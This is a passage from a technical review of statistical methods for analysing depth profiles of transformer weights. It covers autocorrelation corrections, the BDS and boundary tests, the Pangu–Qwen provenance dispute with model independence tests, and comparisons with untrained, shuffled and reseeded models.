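The rotations leave singular values unchanged, but the 64 scales can change them. Suppose a head has four dimensions, and both of its weight matrices are the identity. Tripling the first pair of dimensions in $W_Q$ and dividing it by three in $W_K$ preserves every score at every distance. The singular values of $W_Q$ are then 3, 3, 1 and 1, and its stable rank falls from 4 to 2.2.

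*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that in grouped-query attention, query heads that share a key matrix must all use the same rotation. The same reasoning applies to the scales. With QK-Norm, the scales of individual pairs are no longer free in the weight matrices, but they are free in the gains. For example, multiplying a pair's query gains by three and dividing its key gains by three does not change the model's output.

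*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined how far eight public text encoders and image models use this freedom, by calculating how much rescaling would make the two matrices in each pair equal in norm. The factors lay between 0.837 and 1.077, so one matrix had between 0.70 and 1.16 times the norm of its partner. This near balance is reassuring, and it fits the tendency of weight decay to favour balanced pairs. But equal norms don't guarantee equal spectra, and Kim's figures don't cover the large decoder models that most groupings concern.

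Even mild imbalance can affect decisions based on the numbers. Kim rescaled heads without changing any prediction, then ranked them by the size of their gradients, a common way to choose which heads to prune. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, Kim pruned 22 heads from two versions of one sentiment classifier that had made identical predictions. The lists of pruned heads differed in four heads, and one pruned model scored 50.92% while the other scored 94.84%. Kim measured gradients rather than weight statistics, but norms of separate matrices depend on the scaling in the same way.

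Some imbalance also comes from software. Kim notes that compression tools rescale or rotate weights to make them easier to round or delete, while preserving the model's output. An analyst who downloads a compressed model may therefore find a depth profile that the compression tool created. Using the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ avoids this problem for changes that cancel inside the head. Similarly, the product $W_O W_V$ is a safer basis for comparison than either matrix alone, because rotary encoding does not restrict which changes can cancel between the value and output matrices.

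## Statistical tests for patterns across depth

A statistic that doesn't depend on matrix shape or on how the weights are written down can still show a pattern by chance. Analysts usually check for this with a significance test that treats each layer as a separate observation. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so values from 48 layers can contain far less information than 48 independent measurements.

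### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a sequence with a shifted copy of itself. For a profile $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n-k}(x_l-\bar x)(x_{l+k}-\bar x)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}(x_l-\bar x)^2}.$$

A lag-one autocorrelation near 1 means each layer's value is close to the next layer's, and a negative autocorrelation means the profile tends to zigzag.

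If two profiles are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero, and it varies more when both are smooth. Two smooth curves have few independent ups and downs, so they can easily line up by accident. If the autocorrelations fall off geometrically, with lag-one values $r_x$ and $r_y$, the correlation is about as reliable as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - r_x r_y}{1 + r_x r_y}$$

independent pairs of values. For two 48-layer profiles that each have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, this is $48 \times (1-0.81)/(1+0.81)$, or about 5.

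The p-value for a correlation of $r = 0.8$ depends heavily on the sample size $n$. The usual test statistic is $t = r\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-r^2)}$. With $n = 48$, $t$ is 9.0 and the p-value is about $10^{-11}$. With $n = 5$, $t$ is 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.10, which most researchers wouldn't count as evidence.

Comparing the averages of layer groups has the same problem. The low-kurtosis region in Llama 3.1 405B is 16 layers long. If the autocorrelation is 0.9, the average of 16 neighbouring layers is less precise than the average of two independent ones.

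These corrections are rough, because the analyst has to estimate the autocorrelation from the same few layers. They also assume that the profiles fluctuate around a fixed level. Two steadily declining profiles will have a correlation near 1 whatever caused each decline. Correlating the profiles after subtracting each one's trend is more useful, because it tests whether the two models depart from their trends at the same depths.

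### What the BDS test rejects

In the QK taxonomy, the statistical evidence for patterns across depth comes from the BDS test, which the economists Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman developed for time series. The analyst chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a run length $m$, then does the following:

1. Find the share of pairs of layers whose values differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Call it $C_1$.
2. Find the share of pairs of $m$-layer runs that differ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every position. Call it $C_m$.
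3. Compare $C_m$ with $C_1^m$, its approximate value if the layers were independent, and divide the difference by its standard error.

A profile that rises in equal steps from 1 to 8 over eight layers departs strongly from independence, although it has no groups or boundaries. With a tolerance of 1.5, 7 of the 28 pairs of layers have values that are close enough, meaning they differ by no more than the tolerance, so $C_1 = 0.25$. The seven runs of two adjacent layers form 21 pairs, and 6 of these are close at both positions, so $C_2 \approx 0.29$. Under independence, $C_2$ would be about $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$.

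The taxonomy treats a BDS statistic with an absolute value of 3 or more as strong evidence of dependence. But any smooth trend produces dependence, so a large value can't show that layers form distinct groups, let alone that the layers in a group share a function.

The threshold also relies on an approximation meant for long series, and most models have fewer than 100 layers. Shuffling the layers many times and recalculating the statistic would give a better p-value, but it would still test only whether the layers are independent. Removing a smooth trend first and testing what is left would be more informative.

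Another difficulty is choosing the pattern after seeing the plots. The taxonomy computes four statistics for every model but highlights different ones in different models. With that much choice, some profile is likely to look striking. A fair test would apply the same search to artificial profiles and count how often it finds something equally striking.

### Testing for a boundary

K-means, which the taxonomy uses to sort heads, returns as many clusters as the user requests, and even a good fit doesn't show that the clusters are real. Values evenly spaced along a line have no natural boundaries, but dividing them into $k$ equal groups still leaves only $1/k^2$ of the variance unexplained. Two clusters explain 75% of the variance, three explain 89% and six explain 97%.

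A gradual rise and a sudden jump can produce the same clusters. If one 40-layer profile climbs evenly from 0 to 1 and another is 0 for the first 20 layers and 1 for the last 20, k-means with two clusters splits both in the middle. The largest change between neighbouring layers distinguishes them, since it is 0.026 in the first profile and 1 in the second.

An analyst can test whether a jump is larger than a smooth profile would produce by chance:

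1. Fit a smooth curve to the real profile.
2. Measure the spread and the lag-one autocorrelation of the deviations from the curve.
3. Generate 999 surrogate profiles by adding random noise with the same spread and autocorrelation to the curve.
4. Search the real profile and every surrogate for the strongest boundary, measured for example by the difference between the averages of the three layers on each side.
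5. Count the surrogates whose strongest boundary is at least as strong as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(1+b)/1000$.

If 24 surrogates match or exceed the real profile, the p-value is 0.025. The fourth step has to include every choice the analyst made for the real profile, such as the number of clusters, because the best of 40 possible boundaries will usually look better than one picked in advance.

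The result depends on how flexible the curve is. A very flexible curve follows a real jump, so every surrogate also contains the jump and the test misses the boundary. An ordinary bend can look like a jump if the curve is very stiff. Trying several curves would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

A boundary that passes the test may still come from the design. Trinity Large has ordinary feed-forward blocks in its first six layers and mixture-of-experts blocks after that, so a sharp change at the seventh layer would be unsurprising.

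### Testing for alternation

A steady trend across depth can produce a false positive in a sign test for alternation between layer types. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers that alternate between local and global attention, which makes 23 pairs. A natural test subtracts each local layer's value from that of the global layer after it and counts the signs. If the statistic declines steadily with depth and does not alternate, all 23 differences are negative, and the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^{23}$, or about 0.0000002.

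The trend can also reverse a real effect. In the example below, the statistic falls by 0.02 per layer, and global layers are 0.01 higher than local ones once the trend is removed:

| Layer | Attention | Value | Minus the local layer before it | Minus the mean of both neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | local | 0.995 | – | – |
| 1 | global | 0.985 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 2 | local | 0.955 | – | −0.010 |
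| 3 | global | 0.945 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 4 | local | 0.915 | – | −0.010 |
| 5 | global | 0.905 | −0.010 | – |

Pairing makes the global layers look lower. Comparing each layer with the mean of its two neighbours,

$$d_l = x_l - \frac{x_{l-1}+x_{l+1}}{2},$$

gives the right answer because a linear trend cancels exactly. A steady curve adds the same amount to every $d_l$, so it cancels when the analyst compares the average for global layers with the average for local ones.

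The first and last layers have only one neighbour, which leaves 44 differences. These aren't independent, because each layer's value is used in up to three of them. Even in pure noise, neighbouring differences have a correlation of $-2/3$, so their signs tend to alternate. An ordinary t-test that treated them as independent would detect alternation at the 5% level in about 23% of profiles that contain only noise.

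One solution is to use non-overlapping sets of three layers: 0 to 2, 3 to 5, and so on up to 42 to 44. The middle layer alternates between global and local from one set to the next. If the noise in different layers is independent, so are the 15 comparisons. The two-sided p-value is about 0.00006 when all 15 fit the alternation and about 0.007 when 13 do. This test uses less of the data but is easy to check. The surrogate method for boundaries would also work here, with the size of the alternation in place of the size of the jump.

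Sliding the layout along the profile gives too few positions to compare. A layout that repeats every six layers has only six possible alignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues publicly accused Huawei of deriving its mixture-of-experts model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, relied largely on correlations between depth profiles. They suspected *upcycling*, in which developers start a larger model from the weights of a smaller one and continue training.

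Their method is simple. They took the standard deviation of all the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gave four profiles for each model, and correlated the profiles of different models. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its profile by linear interpolation. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were:

| Matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
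| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. As expected for related models, profiles stayed nearly identical when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and similar when Qwen's developers upcycled a 1.8-billion-parameter model into a mixture of experts. Yoon and colleagues also reported a close match between the feed-forward profiles of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

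Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July 2025. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licence terms of the open-source code they used.

Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but the standard calculation treats layers as independent. Both models have 48 layers. If their profiles had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, a correlation of 0.927 would have a p-value of about 0.02. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so we would expect one or two pairs to correlate that strongly by chance. The true autocorrelations may be lower, which would make the result stronger. The agreement across four matrices is some further evidence, although matrices in the same layer don't vary independently.

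A p-value against zero correlation isn't very informative here. Most pairs of models correlate well above zero, presumably because models with similar designs and recipes have similar trends with depth. To judge the 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, we need to know how often independently trained models of the same depth, with similar designs and recipes, correlate as strongly. The study has little data on this, since nine of its 14 main models belong to the Qwen family. Both models have 48 layers, so comparing them needed no interpolation, which can shift peaks and lower the correlation between models of different depths. Qwen3-30A3B, which also has 48 layers, matched them less closely, but it is only one control.

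Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AWM* that profiles of standard deviations may produce false positives. Zhang (2025) lists Pangu Pro MoE in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* among models "of unclear origin", although the profile method reached 0.996 accuracy on the benchmark Zhang used. A method with a good record on known cases can still be wrong about a new one, especially if the benchmark has few unrelated models with closely matched designs.

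*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the spectra of attention products and gave Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B a similarity score of 0.93 out of 1. Yi-1.5-9B, another 48-layer model, scored only 0.34 with Qwen2.5-14B, so equal depth doesn't explain the match. But Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which have no known shared ancestry, scored 0.78. They have the same depth, width and number of attention heads, so a shared design may have raised their score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B needs further evidence.

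The resemblance is unusual enough to need an explanation, and inherited weights are a plausible one. But a similar design and training recipe could also produce correlated profiles, so telling the two apart requires a test of the individual weights.

### Exact p-values from the order of hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops a test whose null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. Models with different seeds count as independent even if their developers used the same data and recipe.

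The test relies on the hidden units of a feed-forward block having no natural order. Applying the same shuffle to the rows of the gate and up-projection matrices and the columns of the down-projection matrix leaves the model's output unchanged. Random initialisation and common optimisers such as Adam also favour no particular order, so training is exactly as likely to produce the shuffled model as the original.

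This lets analysts simulate alternative versions of model A without training them. If model B is independent of A, it should resemble the real A no more than it resembles the shuffled copies. If $b$ of the $T$ copies are at least as similar to B as the real A is, the p-value is $(1+b)/(T+1)$. This p-value is exact, meaning that for independent models it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, whichever similarity measure analysts use.

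With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version:

1. Compare every hidden unit in a layer of A with every unit in the same layer of B, using the cosine similarity of their up-projection weights.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between this matching and the original order, and convert it to a p-value.

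If two models are unrelated, every matching of their hidden units is equally likely. With three hidden units, the original order would come up by chance one time in six. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

The method also remains valid when the layers' weights are dependent. An analyst can shuffle the units in one layer without shuffling those in any other, so the matchings in different layers are independent under the null hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues can therefore combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which compares $-2\sum \ln p_l$ with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined value of about 0.017.

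A test of all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 7B architecture identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained from a derivative of Llama 2. Its weights had gone through 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2's, but the p-value for the two models was still below $10^{-307}$.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data with different initial weights and data orders. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion training tokens, the p-values from the up-projections were between 0.64 and 0.82. The test correctly found no evidence of dependence, even though the models shared a design, data and training recipe, the factors most likely to make depth profiles alike.

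Someone could hide a copied model from this test by shuffling its hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that runs both models on text and matches their units twice, once by gate values and once by up-projection values. They conjecture that a shuffle can't generally preserve the model's output unless it moves the gate and up-projection values in the same way, so the two matchings should still agree for related models. The second test isn't guaranteed to give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

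Zhang obtains p-values from the token embeddings instead, which also works when the feed-forward blocks differ. The method finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For unrelated models, this should be a random rotation of the $n$ embedding dimensions. For related ones, it should be close to a simple reordering. If $c$ is the trace of the rotation after the best reordering, the p-value satisfies approximately

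$$\ln p \le \ln(n!) - \frac{c^2}{2},$$

where the first term corrects for trying every possible order.

In one experiment, Zhang discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, and continued training with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens, $c$ was 94.5. Half its square is about 4,465, less than $\ln(896!) \approx 5{,}199$, so there was no significant match. After 12 billion tokens, $c$ had risen to 325.9, and the bound on the p-value was about $10^{-20{,}806}$. By then, the new embeddings had adapted to the inherited layers enough for the test to identify the layers' origin.

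### Similarity scores without p-values

AWM and GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, also go beyond each layer's standard deviation, but they produce similarity scores rather than p-values.

AWM, by Zeng and colleagues, compares two models' query and key matrices directly. It first uses the embeddings of tokens that both models share to undo any reordering or sign changes in the residual stream's dimensions. It then compares the query matrices of corresponding layers, and likewise the key matrices, using an unbiased form of CKA. Rotating the queries and keys inside a head doesn't change CKA, so it can't hide that one model was copied from another. The average similarity across layers perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated ones.

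GhostSpec compares the singular values of weight matrices rather than their individual entries. For each layer, Wang and colleagues take the spectra of the query–key and value–output products, keep the largest values and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They then pair up the layers of the two models using an alignment that allows for missing layers but applies a penalty for them. One version of the score uses the average squared difference between paired spectra. Another reduces each spectrum to its mean and correlates the resulting depth profiles, so it has the same autocorrelation problem as the Pangu study.

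On 55 pairs of models, the two versions reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. The F1 score accounts for both missed relatives and false alarms. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its F1 score on those same pairs, so performance on new models may be lower.

| Method | What it compares | How it judges a match |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | standard deviations across layers | correlation |
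| Zhu and colleagues | the order of hidden units | exact p-value |
| Zhang | the rotation between token embeddings | bound on the p-value |
| AWM | aligned query and key matrices | score, checked on known pairs |
| GhostSpec | spectra of attention products | score, with a threshold fitted to known pairs |

Tests of ancestry help researchers study layer groups because they show how many independent observations a recurring pattern represents. For example, they could show whether the decline in all three versions of Mistral 7B counts as one observation or several.

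Comparing individual layers can also expose copying inside a model. Zhang confirmed that the 48 layers of SOLAR-10.7B came from the first 24 and last 24 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, so Mistral's layers 8 to 23 appear twice. A peak at layer 12 of Mistral would initially have appeared at layers 12 and 28 of SOLAR, and an analyst who didn't know about the copying might have taken the two peaks for boundaries between three functional groups.

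## Comparing with untrained, reseeded and redesigned models

A significance test can show that a pattern across depth is too strong to be chance, but not what produced it. Finding the cause takes comparison models that share some of the possible causes and lack others. Five kinds are useful, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Comparison model | If the pattern remains | If the pattern disappears |
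|---|---|---|
| the same model before training (step 0) | training did not create it | it needs training, though the design may still cause it |
| the same weights, shuffled within each matrix | it comes from the size and spread of the entries | it depends on how the entries are arranged |
| the same recipe with a new seed | it is not an accident of one run | it varies by chance |
| the same design with different data | no single corpus explains it | the data help to cause it |
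| the same recipe with one design choice changed | that choice is not necessary for it | that choice helps to cause it |

Untrained and shuffled models need only a file of weights. The others need new training runs, unless someone has already published suitable ones.

### Untrained and shuffled weights

Pythia's developers published its weights at step 0, and for many other models an analyst can rerun the initialisation code. Any pattern already present at step 0 comes from the starting weights, the matrix shapes or the calculation. A pattern's absence at step 0 is weaker evidence of learned function than it seems, because training usually changes the overall size of the weights, so any statistic that depends on size will differ from its starting value.

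Shuffling the entries within each trained matrix is a stricter comparison. It keeps every number, so the standard deviation, kurtosis and Frobenius norm stay the same, but it destroys the arrangement that the singular values depend on. The small matrix from the start, with entries 3, 0, 4 and 5, has a stable rank of 1.11. The 24 ways to arrange those entries give stable ranks of 1.07, 1.11 and 1.25 equally often, so 1.11 is unremarkable for a matrix with those entries.

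Shuffling each head's query and key weights separately would be a good test of Darveshi's Qwen3 peaks. The squared singular values of the shuffled QK matrix would be roughly proportional to $s_Q^2 s_K^2$, where $s_Q$ and $s_K$ are the standard deviations of the query and key weights. If the peak at layers 18 and 19 of Qwen3 14B remained, that would mean the weights there are simply larger. If it disappeared, that would mean the peak depends on how the weights are arranged, for example on the query–key alignment described earlier.

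*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that take little compute, such as reinitialising a single block, rotating a representation at random or using a partly trained checkpoint. A random rotation can't help test singular values because it doesn't change them. Partly trained checkpoints would show when in training a pattern appears.

A comparison with randomly chosen heads needs more than one random draw. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing a random set of heads from Pythia 1B moved its result on an induction test from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the first draw was more extreme than all eight.

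### What random transformers showed about sparse autoencoders

Comparisons with untrained models have already raised problems for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of active units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. A language model then writes an explanation of each latent, which is scored on how well it predicts where the latent is active.

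Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens for each, and scored 100 latents per autoencoder. They compared the trained models with step-0 models and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, keeping each matrix's mean and variance. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding scored near chance, so the score did carry some information.

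On several other measures, the models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, a comparison with step 0 alone can make a tool look more sensitive to learning than it is.

Researchers disagreed about how much the results should count against sparse autoencoders. A LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the explanations were scored. Random models have many latents that respond to a single word, and such latents are easy to explain.

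Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The same latents therefore distinguish trained from random models under a better measure. Earlier work had also found clear differences between the two, in one-layer transformers and in models of board games. Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smaller models too, and they argue that board games differ in structure from language.

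Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed its directions or its activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the three baselines, called "soft-frozen", leaves more room for learning than its name suggests, because each direction can move until its cosine with the random starting direction falls to 0.8, which frees up to 36% of its squared length.

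Studies of layer groupings should run the whole analysis on the comparison model, including the clustering and any labels. Some weight statistics would barely distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. The Weibull shape parameter of feed-forward weights, for example, is nearly the same before and after training.

A layer can contribute to what a model does even if its weights are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of transformers and left every other weight at its random starting value. The models still learned algorithmic tasks. Any statistic of their attention weights would be the same before and after training, even though the trained models used those weights to solve the tasks.

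### Attention heads in retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether retraining a model with a new seed produces the same attention heads. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, with 50 runs each for models of two, four and eight layers and five runs each for 12-layer models. Their measure works as follows:

1. Run two models on the same prompts and record every head's attention pattern.
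2. Compare a head in one model with each head in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the best match, and average it over all the other runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average head stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

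Part of this dip may come from how the heads are matched. If the heads in a layer all resemble one another, almost any of them will have a close match in another model. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinctive. Comparing each layer's score with how well its heads match one another inside a single model would show how much of the dip remains after accounting for this similarity.

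Stability also depended on the optimizer. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues trained a second set of models with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, instead of Adam. This clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and left perplexity nearly unchanged. Two training recipes can therefore produce models that perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

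So a class assigned to a middle-layer head in one checkpoint may not apply to the corresponding head in a retrained model. This problem would affect Darveshi's classification of individual heads more than his layer averages, which might stay the same even if heads swap roles. Both conclusions are uncertain because Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, and two heads with different patterns can have similar spectra.

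### Public models with several seeds

An analyst can measure the stability of spectra directly without training anything, because *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original models, each size has ten seeds, with 154 checkpoints per run.

Each training run was divided into five stages using weight statistics. In the 160-million-parameter models, the changes between stages came at almost the same steps for every seed. The last change came at about step 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1,600 steps. In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked, and the weight statistics departed from those of the other runs long before test scores fell. A researcher with a checkpoint from only one of those two runs could have mistaken the signs of a failing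 run for a property of the design.

These stages describe whole models, so they don't show how a depth profile varies between seeds. Computing the profiles from the released files would be an easy and useful next step, but the choice of files matters. The suite also includes 160-million-parameter models that are supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that these are a "perturbed reproduction" of Pythia-160M.

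The error is easy to miss because the step-0 files are as far from the original as independent random weights should be, about $\sqrt 2$ times the size of the weights. But the trained models were trained from the weights stored at step 1. The embedding's padding rows show this, because weight decay shrinks them without changing their direction. Between step 1 and the end of training, their direction barely changed, with a cosine above 0.999999997. The models in which both the starting weights and the data order vary do use new seeds, so they are the safer choice.

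The choice of statistic also matters. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia-70M seeds and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed completely on another until McCann rotated the activations to match. Comparing weights entry by entry, or vector by vector as Min and Wang's index does, would therefore make two seeds look unrelated even if they had learned the same thing. Rotating the stream by $R$ turns a QK matrix $M$ into $R M R^\top$, which has the same singular values, so the rotation doesn't change spectral profiles.

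Rerunning an analysis with new random seeds doesn't show how much the result would vary if the model were retrained. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) fitted 20 probes to one GPT-2 checkpoint and got a narrow confidence interval, from 0.2817 to 0.2827. The paper notes that this interval leaves out variation between checkpoints, datasets and model families. Running k-means 20 times on one model would have the same limitation.

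Even a pattern that recurs in every seed may come from the optimiser. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained toy networks with four and five layers, in six runs per depth. In the first layer, the singular values grew as the fourth root of the noise variance in each direction. In the last layer they shrank at the same rate, and the layers between scaled all directions equally. Stochastic gradient descent produces this difference between outer and inner layers even though the network's overall function doesn't require it, since the scaling in the first and last layers cancels out.

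### Equal updates at every depth

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a new objective, usually changes its later layers most. This could reflect how computation is organised across the layers, or it could arise because later layers are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this pattern by changing the training recipe directly.

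Billa carried out 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each run compared the model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, allowing for rotations, and fitted a straight line to the amount of change. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Billa then rescaled the update after every step so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion,

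$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001 .$$

This keeps the direction of each update and removes the differences in size. The results depended on the model and on the objective:

| Model | Block type | Objective | Ordinary slope | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | sequential | next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
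| GPT-2 medium | sequential | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In a sequential block, the feed-forward part receives the output of attention, while in a parallel block both parts read the same input. SimCSE trains a model to tell sentences apart. By Billa's count, the slope survived in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel ones. (A third parallel case had a slope of 0.018, which Billa treats as a collapse in this count but as a survival in another.)

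The contrast between block types did not hold at larger sizes. For next-token prediction with equal updates, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, so Pythia, the parallel model, now had the steeper profile. The families also differ in data and tokenizer, and Billa says a causal claim would need models that differ only in block type.

A slope of zero may also be the wrong baseline, because each layer receives the changes made by all the layers before it, so equal updates need not produce equal changes in the representations. Applying random updates of the same relative size would show what slope to expect when no depth is special. Equalizing the updates can also add noise. With objectives such as SimCSE, the early layers receive almost no gradient, and Billa suggests that scaling up their tiny updates mostly amplifies noise.

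### Starting a model with a trained model's spectrum

The eleven GPT-2-style models in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* share a design but were trained on different corpora. They therefore allow a comparison across training data, though not an exact one, because they also differ in number of parameters. Their shared depth trends were clearer after standardising each model's values, so their profiles are more similar in shape than in size.

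The same paper then tried to build the trends into new models before training. Its new models all had 24 layers and trained on about 6 billion tokens, with one seed for each way of choosing the starting weights:

| Starting weights | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| standard random weights | 21.68 |
| weights copied from a Chinese GPT-2 model, with new embeddings | 21.68 |
| random, with a copied profile of sizes | 22.06 |
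| random, with copied sizes and spectral shape | 22.24 |
| the same, rescaled to match trained models | 21.93 |

None of the imitations beat standard random weights. With only one seed, differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. This fits Borodin and colleagues' finding that models store what they learn in specialised training mainly in their singular vectors.

The spectral part of the test may get the trend with depth backwards. The method multiplies the $i$-th of $n$ singular values by $\exp(-\lambda(z)\,i/n)$, with $\lambda(z) = 5(1-z)$, where $z$ is relative depth. If $z$ runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, this concentrates the spectrum most in the first layer and leaves the last layer's spectrum unchanged. In the trained models, the spectrum is more concentrated in the final layers.

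How training changed the imposed profiles is more relevant to layer groupings. Training partly overwrote them, but the finished models still differed according to how they were initialised. The runs used a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 for 90,000 steps. By the earlier calculation for random updates, less than 1% of the initial squared weights would remain after that many steps at a constant learning rate. Initialisation can evidently affect the weights for longer than that calculation predicts, perhaps because it leads the model to a different solution.

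### A factorial design

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several design choices. A small one for layer groupings could combine two attention schedules (global attention in every layer, or alternating sliding-window and global layers) with two norm placements (pre-norm or peri-norm). With three seeds for each combination, this takes 12 training runs.

Neither choice changes the shape of the large matrices, so within each seed all four designs can start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) pairs its runs this way, which removes much of the variation between seeds from each comparison. The statistic should not depend on a matrix's overall scale, because norm placement affects whether that scale matters. One option is stable rank, computed after multiplying the norm gains into the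 weights.

For depth range $l$, design $d$ and seed $s$, the statistic splits into

$$y_{lds} = \mu + D_l + A_{ld} + S_{ls} + \varepsilon_{lds}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $D_l$ is how far the average at depth $l$ lies from it. $A_{ld}$ is how far design $d$ departs from the average of all designs at that depth, $S_{ls}$ is the same for seed $s$, and $\varepsilon_{lds}$ is the residual. The design term splits further into

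$$A_{ld} = a\,\alpha_l + n\,\nu_l + an\,\kappa_l,$$

where $a$ is −1 for global attention and +1 for alternating attention, and $n$ is −1 for pre-norm and +1 for peri-norm. The last term, the interaction, measures whether the effect of one choice depends on the other.

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. Each cell gives the average stable rank of the QK matrices for three seeds, and the peak is the middle value minus the mean of the early and late values.

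| Attention | Norm | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Average peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| global | pre-norm | 49, 51, 50 | 83, 79, 78 | 62, 59, 59 | 25 |
| alternating | pre-norm | 49, 49, 52 | 77, 77, 74 | 60, 59, 61 | 21 |
| global | peri-norm | 50, 50, 50 | 70, 69, 65 | 60, 60, 60 | 13 |
| alternating | peri-norm | 48, 50, 52 | 58, 55, 55 | 62, 58, 60 | 1 |

Squaring each term and adding it up over all 36 values gives:

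| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| depth | 2,400 | 69.0% |
| design | 1,008 | 29.0% |
| seed | 48 | 1.4% |
| residual | 24 | 0.7% |

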